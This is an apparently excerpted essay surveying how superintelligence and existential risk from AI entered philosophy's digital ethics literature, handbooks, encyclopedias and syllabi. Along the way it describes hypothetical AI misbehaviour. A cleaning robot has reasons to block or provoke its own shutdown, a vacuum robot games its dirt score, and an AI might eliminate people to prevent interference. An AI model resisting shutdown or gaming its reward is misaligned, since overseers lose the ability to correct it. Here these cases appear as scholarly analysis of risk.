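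In December 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI-Impacts). Müller, who helped to organise it, calls it the first conference in AI ethics, though that depends on what counts as AI ethics. Roboticists and philosophers had met in Sanremo in 2004 to discuss the ethics of robots, and an American symposium in 2005 dealt with "machine ethics", or how to make machines behave morally. But Müller is right that researchers began organising around the worry about superintelligence early. The first workshop in the series on fairness and accountability in machine learning, which became one of the main venues for research on biased algorithms, took place two years after AGI-Impacts. Existential risk therefore entered AI ethics early, rather than being added after the field had settled on present harms.

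Mainstream philosophers paid little attention to either subject. Müller wrote in 2022 that, as far as he could tell, leading journals such as *Mind*, *Ethics* and the *Journal of Philosophy* had never published a paper on digital ethics.

### Asking the experts

Müller and Bostrom also surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in AGI-Impacts and a companion conference on AGI, participants in an earlier conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

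Müller and Bostrom then asked how good or bad the long-term effects of such machines would be for humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance to the worst answer, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". People who had attended the AGI conferences gave it 24 percent, while the most-cited authors gave it 8 percent. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so they pulled the average up. People who travel to Oxford for a conference on the risks of AGI probably already think those risks are serious. But 8 percent was still a remarkable figure for the most-cited authors to give about their own field, even allowing for the 71 of them who did not reply.

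### *Superintelligence* and the open letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a much larger audience in 2014. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Some philosophers were scornful. John Searle reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* together with one by Floridi, and argued that computers have no beliefs or desires and so could never decide to kill anyone. Searle's objection doesn't address much of Bostrom's argument, which is about what a system would do whether or not it wants anything, as when a chess program takes its opponent's queen.

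People who shared Bostrom's worry also found weak points in the book. Like Cooper, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed to the gap between what most possible systems would be like and what engineers will probably build. He used the example of an aeroplane with a hundred windows, each of which the designers can leave open or sealed. Only one of the 2^100 combinations has every window sealed, yet passengers don't expect to find one open, because designers don't pick at random.

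In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American organisation, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Stephen Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many leading AI researchers. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone could oppose. It did not mention extinction or the singularity. An attached paper listed topics ranging from the law on self-driving cars to the control of much more capable systems. The signatures therefore show that these researchers accepted AI safety as a subject, but not that they agreed with Bostrom. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

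Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, later declined to renew the remaining staff contracts, and closed the institute in April 2024. By then the institute's subject had spread to many other universities and to the AI companies.

### What changed on the way

Kurzweil had made dated forecasts about a singularity. By 2014 philosophers were mostly discussing conditional arguments in which disaster follows if people build a superintelligent system and fail to control it. These arguments were easier to examine, because a reader can reject one premise and see what still follows. They were also harder to refute by waiting, since Bostrom's argument, unlike Kurzweil's forecasts, sets no date.

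Burden and colleagues describe the years after 2000 as a shift from futurism towards decision theory, with AI systems treated as agents that maximise expected value. Work by Soares and colleagues on an off switch is a good example of what this shift made possible. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 10 points for a clean house. If it scores nothing when somebody switches it off, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it scores 20, it has a reason to frighten its owners into pressing it. The engineers could try to make it indifferent to being switched off by giving it exactly the score it would have expected from carrying on. But then it has a reason to take reckless gambles, because when one goes badly it can get itself switched off and lose nothing. People can follow this argument, or look for a mistake in it, without believing in a singularity or even in superintelligence.

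The tone became more cautious as the method changed. The Singularity Institute, which had begun by trying to build a superintelligence, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around the start of 2013. Bostrom expected enormous benefits from superintelligence in 2003 and still did in 2014, but most of his 2014 book is about what could go wrong. More recently, many researchers prefer the term "transformative AI", which describes a system by its effects and avoids the question of how intelligent it is.

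### The older academic line

Academics were voicing this worry themselves by the 1950s, rather than borrowing it from futurists. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, but he defended conjectures as a guide to useful research. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-range predictions about AI, quotes a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with his colleague John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion belongs to the same line of thought.

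Norbert Wiener, whom Bynum treats as the founder of computer ethics, came closest to the modern argument. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that when people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns to plan wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the expense of everything its owners care about, including the nation's survival. Decades later, this became known as the alignment problem. Wiener had also written in 1950 that a small group could use such machines to control everyone else.

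In 1964, Hilary Putnam asked a different question, whether a robot could be conscious and have civil rights. He concluded that people would have to decide whether to treat robots as members of their community, because no discovery could settle the matter. Müller thinks the discussion of the singularity and existential risk has revived the interest Putnam took in how people and machines should relate. Putnam's paper appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the journals in which Müller found nothing on digital ethics, presumably because he counted the paper as philosophy of mind.

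The idea of machines escaping human control began among mathematicians and statisticians at universities and research laboratories. Futurists kept discussing it during decades when few philosophers cared about it, and added hopes of immortality and life in space.

### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the futurist origins of these ideas discredit the whole enterprise. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and made their full case in a 2024 paper. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community to improve how people reason. Effective altruists try to do as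 much good as possible with limited money and time.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the argument. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race for AGI to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They believe that racism, ableism and other prejudices of that movement are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, draws on this critique to argue that the promised utopia for "humanity" leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups.

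Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom, then a postgraduate student, used a racial slur in an email to the Extropians list and claimed that white people are more intelligent than black people. He apologised for the email and repudiated it in 2023. Grba objects that Bostrom did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom had written that he would leave the question of genetic differences between groups to others, and that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term.

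Grba also finds eugenics in *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity's abilities will decline because less intelligent people have more children. Bostrom's argument about AI does not depend on this possibility, and he pointed out that measured IQ had been rising and that genetic change would be far too slow to matter.

In *The TESCREAL Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen believes that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine what it is like. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both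 believe in elections and free speech. *Making AI Inevitable* similarly observes that experts who disagree over whether AGI will be a blessing or a curse all treat its arrival as urgent.

Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as though they held all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Globaia, an organisation that has turned the TESCREAL paper into a data set, gives the same caution and notes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. Turing and Wiener do not fit the bundle either, since they worried about AI decades before extropianism existed.

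Statistics offers a useful comparison. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the modern theory of correlation, regression and experimental design, were all committed eugenicists, and some of their work was meant to serve that cause. Researchers can still use regression, including to measure whether an algorithm treats black defendants unfairly, because anyone can check whether the method works. Assumptions inherited from a field's founders deserve suspicion when nobody has checked them since. The assumption that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence is plausibly one of these, given its history in IQ testing. But if it is false, it is false for the reasons the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, regardless of who thought of it.

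### Heaven, judgement and the machine

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world, and found the same pattern in both. Believers feel trapped in a flawed world and a weak body, expect history to end soon, and look forward to a perfect world in which they will have new bodies. For Kurzweil the new body is a computer. Geraci also noticed that such promises help to win prestige and money for research. According to an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, talk of superintelligence also sometimes has "clear religious undertones", such as all-knowing beings and the promise of immortality.

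This reading fits Kurzweil very well. He gives a date for the transformation, expects to live forever if he survives until then, and hopes to bring back his dead father as an AI. It fits Bostrom less well, because a religious apocalypse is usually inevitable and ends with the rescue of the faithful, whereas Bostrom thinks that people may be able to prevent the catastrophe and that nobody will be rescued if they don't. However, the vast future of happy minds he describes does resemble a heaven.

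Torres calls the TESCREAL beliefs a secular religion. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that this isn't sinister. Even a close resemblance to religion would prove little about the risk from AI. Nuclear missiles were a real threat throughout the Cold War, even though people described nuclear war in the language of the Book of Revelation.

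Grba borrows a test from another critic. He writes that in many stories about AI, one can replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. The test works well on claims that a superintelligence would cure every disease or solve physics, because the word stands in for an explanation that nobody has. It does not work on the cleaning robot and its off switch, because each step in that argument has a stated reason. Grba is also wrong to say that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would come about. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on possible routes, including ordinary AI research, brain emulation and the biological enhancement of people. Grba could still reply that the chapter is speculative.

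### When origins matter

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a genetic fallacy, since people can believe something true for a bad reason. Even if Bostrom had thought of the orthogonality thesis because he loved science fiction, the question would still be whether a very intelligent system can have a terrible goal, and Dung and Railton can argue about that without mentioning the Extropians.

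Origins do matter when a reader has to take somebody's word for something. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which Burden and colleagues cite as the most rigorous assessment they know of, contains both kinds of claim. Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, from its becoming feasible to build powerful AI agents to their permanently disempowering humanity. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

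0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Anyone can check the multiplication or ask whether a step is missing, but the six probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements. Someone who halved three of them would get about 0.6 percent, and someone who put every step at 90 percent would get 53 percent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had spent large sums on reducing risks from AI and had offered the Future of Humanity Institute up to about £13.4 million in 2018. This is a reason to find out what probabilities people outside his circle would give the six steps, though not a reason to distrust his arithmetic.

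How much we can learn from a person's claim depends on how likely they would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then a researcher calls it dangerous. If the researcher says this about 90 percent of dangerous systems and 90 percent of safe ones, the reader should stay at 10 percent. If the researcher says it about 90 percent of dangerous systems but only 30 percent of safe ones, the reader should move to 25 percent. Money and friendship can make even an honest researcher's testimony less informative, since people who doubt the danger are less likely to apply for the job.

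In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions through which people in AI safety recruit newcomers and produce knowledge. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from the same community, take a job in AI, and then write papers that the community's forums discuss and its donors pay for. When many people with this background agree that the risk is 10 percent, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached the figure separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths.

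Some of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose foundation began to fund such work on a large scale in 2022. That September, the foundation announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly raise or lower its estimates about AI, including its estimate of the risk. Paying for disagreement is a good way to correct a biased literature, but Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November, and the foundation shut down before it could award the prizes. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

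Grba argues that AI companies also benefit from warning about AGI, because the warnings let them show off a social conscience, win support for carrying on business as before, and strengthen the case for licensing only the most prominent companies to build it. *Whose Safety?* adds that fear of an apocalypse has spurred some people to build AGI before anyone else does. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, for example, partly because they worried about who would control advanced AI. These motives are good reasons to discount a company's warnings, and equally its assurances that its systems are safe. They give no reason to discount the warnings of Wiener, who had nothing to sell, and little reason to discount those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

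Digital ethics often takes its problems from outside philosophy. Müller points out that traditional philosophers often consider a problem worth studying because earlier philosophers discussed it, whereas a problem in digital ethics also has to matter in practice, so it often comes up elsewhere first. For example, nobody objected that Moor's case of the bank programmer came from business.

This history may have left a deeper bias in the literature. For about twenty years, most of the people with the time and money to work on superintelligence already thought it was dangerous, and they spent more effort on improving the argument for that view than on looking for reasons to reject it. Gallow and Thorstad published their detailed objections only in the 2020s. A philosopher who finds more good papers for the risk than against it should therefore allow for how few people were paid to argue against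 it.

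## What do handbooks and encyclopedias of ethics say about them?

The choice of chapters in a handbook of digital ethics, or of sections in an encyclopedia entry, is good evidence of what specialists thought the field included. That evidence may be out of date, because a large edited volume takes years to produce and its contributors may have finished writing long before it was published.

### From nothing to a few references

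In *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, the editors Himma and Tavani (2008) complained that earlier anthologies had been too narrow, and Deborah Johnson wrote in the foreword that the volume "defines the field as a whole". Yet none of the 27 chapters has AI, the singularity or human extinction in its title. The topics covered include email spam, plagiarism, file sharing and the duties of librarians. The part on responsibility and risk includes a method that software developers can use to check a project for ethical risks. The gravest danger with its own chapter is cyber conflict, where Dorothy Denning asks whether a state may disable the computers of an adversary that has threatened its territory.

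By then Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had been in print for six years and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for three. James Moor, who later co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, co-wrote the handbook's chapter on spam.

Floridi's *Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2010) has fifteen chapters, and again none is about superintelligence. The closest are those on artificial agents and new technologies. Clarke (2010), in *On new technologies*, considers the view that worries about future technologies are "just science fiction" and distract people from existing ones. He contrasts this with the view that people should try to foresee ethical problems before a technology arrives, which requires working out what technologies are likely to become real. For technologies already in use, he concentrates on privacy, individual autonomy and safety.

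The chapters of Floridi (2010) share a bibliography, which lists *Existential Risks* and Bostrom's "Transhumanist FAQ". So at least one contributor had used Bostrom's work, though the book has no chapter on it.

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky write the ethics chapter

*The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is a handbook of AI rather than of ethics. Its editors, the philosophers Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, gave the ethics chapter to two people already known for warning about superintelligence. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) nevertheless begins with the example of a bank that uses machine learning to decide which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm is not given applicants' race, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When somebody tests it with ten equally qualified applications, it accepts the white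 applicants and rejects the black ones. One possible explanation is that it relies on information that correlates with race, such as where an applicant used to live.

According to their opening outline, Bostrom and Yudkowsky then discuss how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence, whether AI systems could have moral status, how artificial minds might differ from ours, and finally superintelligence. They use the chess computer Deep Blue to show why safety gets harder. Its programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves to make it superhuman, because if they could have worked out every move in advance, they could have played as well as it did. The programmers could only expect that its moves would tend to win.

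Bostrom and Yudkowsky opened their 2014 chapter with an example of algorithmic bias, a problem few philosophers were writing about at the time and one that many critics later accused people like them of ignoring. Neither of them went on to do much work on it, though.

### A quarter of an anthology

Superintelligence got much more room in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a 500-page collection edited by the New York University philosopher S. Matthew Liao. One of its four parts is called "The Long-Term Impact of Superintelligence". The philosopher John Symons reviewed the book some years later in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that the part on the near future has essays on mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and the shape of sex robots, but none on privacy, bias, opacity, trust, fairness or explainability. He considers this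 omission the book's most serious weakness.

The timing explains some of this. Much of the book came out of a 2016 conference, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published two years earlier, still shaped the debate. Symons thinks AI ethics has since moved from speculative long-term worries towards the effects that AI and other data-driven technologies already have.

In one of the essays, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn look beyond whether superintelligence will kill everyone. They suppose that it will arrive soon and ask what governments should do, including how artificial minds should share in political power and who should control their reproduction. These two questions are connected, because if every artificial mind had a vote, one could make a hundred million copies of itself the night before an election, and the copies would outnumber the voters in most countries. Preventing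 this would require either restricting copying or giving up the rule of one mind, one vote.

Symons suspects that some of this work depends on "unrealistically optimistic predictions" about when the singularity will arrive. That judgement looks less safe now that AI is measurably speeding up AI research. He still finds the essay valuable as a kind of philosophical fable. Early modern philosophers imagined a state of nature, without any government, to think about what governments are for. A reader can use the singularity in a similar way, to ask what rich countries would owe to poor ones if AI made the rich ones enormously richer. Ordinary economic growth raises the same question, so the answer is useful even if the singularity never comes.

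This is a good defence of imagining superintelligence, but it applies much less well to existential risk. A fable can clarify what rich countries owe to poor ones, but how much a government should spend on preventing extinction depends on whether extinction could really happen, which a fable can't show.

### Filed under the 2100s

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm discuss "Singularity and Value Alignment" after machine bias, opacity and the moral status of robots. They introduce the topic almost apologetically, writing that some authors have thought theories about the moral status of robots belong to science fiction, and that "the same can be said about the next topic".

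They also sort the problems of AI by date. They class bias, privacy and autonomous weapons as short-term problems of the early twenty-first century, place AI governance and mass automation between the 2040s and 2100, and put the singularity, mass unemployment and space colonisation after that. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, about twenty years ahead of this timetable. The timetable was also out of line with expert opinion when they wrote, since the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey had put a 50 percent chance on machines doing most human jobs by 2040.

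In the section itself, Gordon and Nyholm take the risk more seriously than this. They report that some philosophers dismiss superintelligence as a myth, while Toby Ord thinks AI should be treated like nuclear weapons, without siding with either. Most of the section is about how to prevent a disaster. Bostrom wants to give the machine the right goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes instead that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

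The uncertainty matters most for safety. Imagine that a household robot is considering whether to throw out its owner's old letters. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this would please her, which it values at 10, and a 40 percent chance that it would upset her, which it values at −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits and lets her stop it whenever she would be upset, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. This gives the robot a reason to let her overrule it, which Bostrom's paperclip machine never had. The robot loses that reason if it becomes certain that it knows what she wants, even if it is wrong.

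Gordon and Nyholm raise the separate problem of whose preferences the machine should satisfy. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who suggests looking for fair principles that people with different values could all accept. Gordon and Nyholm leave open how likely people are to agree on such principles.

### One chapter in thirty-seven

*The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2023) is the most direct test of whether digital ethics includes existential risk, since it covers the whole field under its present name. Its editor, Carissa Véliz, gave existential risk one of the 37 chapters, compared with four for friendship, love and sex. The chapter is in the last part, "The Future", between one on brain uploading and one on the future of work. That part also includes a chapter on whether to quit social media, which people can already do, so a place in it doesn't necessarily mean that a subject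 is remote.

Véliz put a separate chapter on value alignment, by Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi, in the part on the design of technology. Its subtitle is "From Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety". The handbook therefore presents alignment as a problem for designers and extinction as a problem for the future, even though alignment is the main way people hope to prevent extinction.

Vold and Harris wrote their handbook chapter, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), before the current wave of language models. They describe existing AI as limited to specific tasks and note that many scholars think general AI is a long way off. That was a fair description in 2021, but ChatGPT had made it seem dated by the time the handbook came out.

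Vold and Harris use a distinction between direct and indirect existential risks. A risk is direct if the event itself would kill everyone, as a burst of gamma rays that struck the whole planet might. It is indirect if the event would take away what people need to survive. A nuclear war, for example, would probably leave many people alive, but they could die out over the following years if the land became uninhabitable. Vold and Harris examine three ways in which AI might pose an existential risk and conclude that the danger is mostly indirect.

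#### The control problem

About half of the chapter is on the control problem, because Vold and Harris regard it as the only one of the three dangers that is new with AI. They complain that its defenders rarely set out the argument explicitly, and they reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. If they did, they might not be able to control it.
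3. So people could build an AI system that they can't control.
4. How intelligent a system is and what goals it has are logically independent.
5. So people could build an AI system that they can't control and whose goals conflict with human values.
6. AI systems are likely to converge on subgoals that are bad for people.
7. So people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

This conclusion is much weaker than Bostrom's. He argued that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, whereas Vold and Harris conclude only that people could build something dangerous. Someone who is sure that engineers will solve the control problem in time can accept all seven steps.

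Vold and Harris also use "decisive strategic advantage" in a weaker sense than Bostrom, for whom it means enough power to dominate the world. They mean ability well above the human level in some important area, so a system could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion if it controlled, say, the stock markets or a country's military decisions. This makes the first premise easier to believe but the second harder. They support the second with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with some moves that its engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. But people can often stop things they can't predict, and the engineers could have switched AlphaGo off at any point in the match.

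The fifth step also has a gap, because the third step is about what people could build, while the fourth is only about what is logically possible. A mountain of solid gold is logically possible, but nobody could build one. To reach the fifth step, Vold and Harris need a reason to think engineers might actually give a powerful system bad goals.

In discussing value alignment, Vold and Harris show how easily a goal can go wrong. They borrow an example from Russell in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that does this very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. In a more everyday example, designers score a vacuum-cleaning robot by how much dirt it picks up, so it learns to dump the dirt and pick it up again. Existing systems often find tricks like this, but Vold and Harris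 note that it is unclear whether more intelligent systems would too.

They also worry that human values may not be good enough to copy, a problem the usual examples leave out. If slave-owners in 1750 had built a superintelligence and aligned it perfectly with their own values, it might have kept slavery going forever. Humanity would not have gone extinct, but such a permanent tyranny could well count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. So engineers would have to get the machine to share our values and also leave room for moral progress.

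Vold and Harris conclude that the control problem is a real but "(very) low probability" risk, and an indirect one. But earlier in the chapter they say they don't intend to assign probabilities, because nobody can test such claims, and they never explain how they arrived at "very low". Readers can't tell whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million, which would call for very different responses.

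The second part is doubtful for another reason. Vold and Harris mention a direct risk, in which a powerful AI system deliberately wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with its plans. They set this scenario apart from the control problem because they think such a system would need something like consciousness or strong intentions. But they have already explained, correctly, that the control problem requires neither malice nor consciousness, since a system could harm people merely because this helped it reach its goal. Killing people to prevent interference would be an example of this. Even if they are right to call the risk from the control problem indirect, the word describes only how people would die. Everyone could still die, for example in a famine after a machine covered all the farmland with factories.

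#### Races and weapons

The second danger Vold and Harris examine is a race between companies or countries to build advanced AI. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its system safe. If it stops to do that work, it loses its lead, whereas with a year's lead it could finish and still be ahead. A company also risks its lead if a safety measure makes its system slower or less capable. A close race therefore encourages everyone to skimp on safety. Vold and Harris conclude that this poses an existential risk only indirectly, by making it more likely that somebody loses control of a system. Adding the risk from racing to the risk from the control problem would therefore largely count the same risk twice.

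A race could also lead to war. If a government believes a rival is about to gain a lasting advantage through AI, it may attack first. The weapons need not involve AI, and Vold and Harris leave open whether such a war would threaten humanity's existence.

Vold and Harris are more specific about nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Submarines provide much of this ability because they are hard to find. If AI could help one country track all of its enemy's submarines, a surprise attack might look winnable, and the enemy would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. The danger exists even if there is no such tracking system, as long as the enemy believes there is. Vold and Harris rate this as an indirect global catastrophic risk and "perhaps" an existential one.

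Weapons are the third danger. Somebody could use AI to design an airborne virus, launch a country's nuclear missiles or attack the systems that manage satellites. Vold and Harris call this threat serious but theoretically straightforward, because people can turn many technologies into weapons, and AI would be only one of several causes. They judge autonomous weapons similarly, comparing the kind of risk to that of nuclear weapons, though autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start. They also consider Geoffrey Hinton's worry that armed drones might somehow learn to act without their human controllers and go on a rampage. They point out that this would be a case of misuse if a hacker took over the drones, but the control problem again if the drones began to improve themselves and developed goals of their own.

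They are right that the danger from weapons is not unique to AI, but that is a reason to give it less space in a chapter about AI, not to think it less likely. A virus designed with AI's help could kill as many people as a superintelligence could.

In their chapter for Véliz's handbook, Vold and Harris thank colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for contributing to its ideas. People connected with such a centre have some incentive to make the danger look large, so Vold and Harris's judgement that it is very unlikely is more informative than the same judgement from a sceptic.

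### The Stanford entry, 2020 and 2026

Vincent Müller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two quite different versions, which show how one specialist's treatment of the subject changed in six years. In the 2020 version, "Singularity" is the last of ten debates. It was still last in the archived copy from winter 2023, after hundreds of experts had signed the public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In the 2026 revision, the section is called "Superintelligence & Existential Risk" and comes eighth of ten. It is still about 1,500 words long.

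The new title matters more than the new position. Müller moved employment, previously sixth, into a broad section on society, politics and economics near the end, and gave policy its own section after that. These changes would have moved superintelligence up even if he had thought no better of it. The new title shifts the emphasis from a forecast about technology to a danger for people, and "singularity" now appears only in a subheading.

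#### What Müller cut

In 2020 Müller wrote that the philosophically interesting question was whether the singularity is "just a 'myth'", as Floridi and the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had argued. In the 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he no longer treats their view as central and mentions them only as people who "tried to stop the discussion".

He also dropped the section's closing passage, which reported that some critics wanted an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI and saw less need for the "big ethics" of existential risk. One of them, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, had joked that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. A student who reads only the 2026 section won't find this objection, although it is still one of the most common.

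Müller also dropped his objection that Kurzweil and Bostrom treat intelligence as a single scale on which one can rank every agent. This is a pity, because it was one of the better objections in the old version and nobody has refuted it. He had also written that nobody had investigated the assumptions behind superintelligence in detail. Thorstad, Gallow, Dung and others have since done so, and the 2026 version lists their work instead.

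Losing the discussion of the Fermi paradox does less harm. Physicists have long wondered why we see no sign of life elsewhere in the universe when it could have developed in so many places. In 2020 Müller mentioned the idea that intelligent species may be bound to discover AI and destroy themselves with it. But AI is a poor explanation, because a system that had wiped out its makers might well go on to gather resources across its galaxy, as Bostrom expects, and then we ought to see signs of it.

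#### What he added and what he kept

Much of the new material comes from recent philosophical literature. Müller refers to survival stories, the debate about fanaticism, and an argument that misuse of AI and misaligned AI can both lead to existential catastrophe. On fanaticism, he remarks that erring on the side of caution has drawbacks too. He also asks whether superintelligence would arrive suddenly or gradually, because the risk may differ.

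In 2020 he wrote that it doesn't really matter whether the catastrophe comes in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In the 2026 version he changed the numbers to 3, 30 and 3,000. Both versions end with a list of slogans to show how quickly opinions about AI change. He changed the one he takes from Bostrom's 2014 book from "AI may kill us all" to "AI may well kill us all", though the book itself had not changed.

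The claim that the discussion "has moved to the mainstream" is also new. Müller supports it mainly by noting that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme in the major AI companies, which shows that the idea has influence but not that ethicists accept it. Elsewhere in the revised section, he describes the positions of those who argue about existential risk as hardened and writes that some of the discussion of long-term risk is moving away from superintelligence and back towards AI risks in general. That is close to what Symons observed, so the two disagree less than it first seems. Existential risk can become much better known while taking up a smaller share of a rapidly growing field.

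The field has grown. Müller thinks more work on the ethics of AI and robotics has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before. He says mainstream philosophy journals, which used to ignore AI and computing, now publish papers on them. Four years earlier, he had found no papers on digital ethics in several of the leading ones.

In both versions, Müller says he includes the subject because those who reject the arguments might be wrong. He also questions, in both, how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI is about AI and how much is about a technology that people have imagined.

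In the new introduction, he also suggests that the problems people consider important often depend on where they come from. Racial discrimination and economic injustice are more prominent in some societies, while superintelligence perhaps seems more central to people in affluent and peaceful ones. If so, a handbook whose contributors mostly work at universities in rich countries will tend to give superintelligence more room than a worldwide field would. The *Oxford Handbook* gave it only one chapter, even with this possible bias.

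### The newest handbooks

Müller's bibliography lists several recent handbooks and surveys, including volumes edited by David Gunkel (2024), by Nathalie Smuha (2025), by Martin Hähnel and Müller himself (2025), and by Nyholm, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli (2026). For collections on the risks of AGI, however, he recommends the same three specialised books as he did in 2020. They date from 2016, 2017 and 2018, and he edited one of them. Either no general handbook has replaced them, or he did not update that sentence when he revised the rest.

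The same few people wrote or edited several of these works. Müller wrote the Stanford entry and the history chapter in the *Oxford Handbook*, and had already organised the 2012 Oxford conference and surveyed experts with Bostrom. Nyholm co-wrote the *Internet Encyclopedia* article, contributed a chapter on robots to the *Oxford Handbook*, and co-edited the 2026 volume. Floridi, who thinks the singularity is a myth, edited the 2010 handbook, which had no chapter on it, and wrote the opening chapter of the 2008 handbook. These works might have presented the scope of digital ethics rather differently if Müller and Floridi had been in each other's roles.

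## How much of this is taught in ethics courses?

Syllabi are a better guide than edited books to how much teachers of digital ethics value existential risk as a topic. A lecturer with twelve weeks has to drop something else to cover it, while an editor with 37 chapters can include it without leaving much out. Several researchers have collected syllabi and counted their topics, but none set out to measure existential risk, and their categories often mix it with other topics.

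### Eight courses in thirty-one

Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, examined 31 AI ethics courses at 22 American universities, sorted their topics and readings into categories, and counted how many courses touched on each. Bias, including discrimination and fairness, appeared in 87 percent of the courses, automation and robots in 71 percent, law and policy in 55 percent, and privacy in 32 percent. "Future of AI" appeared in 26 percent, or eight courses.

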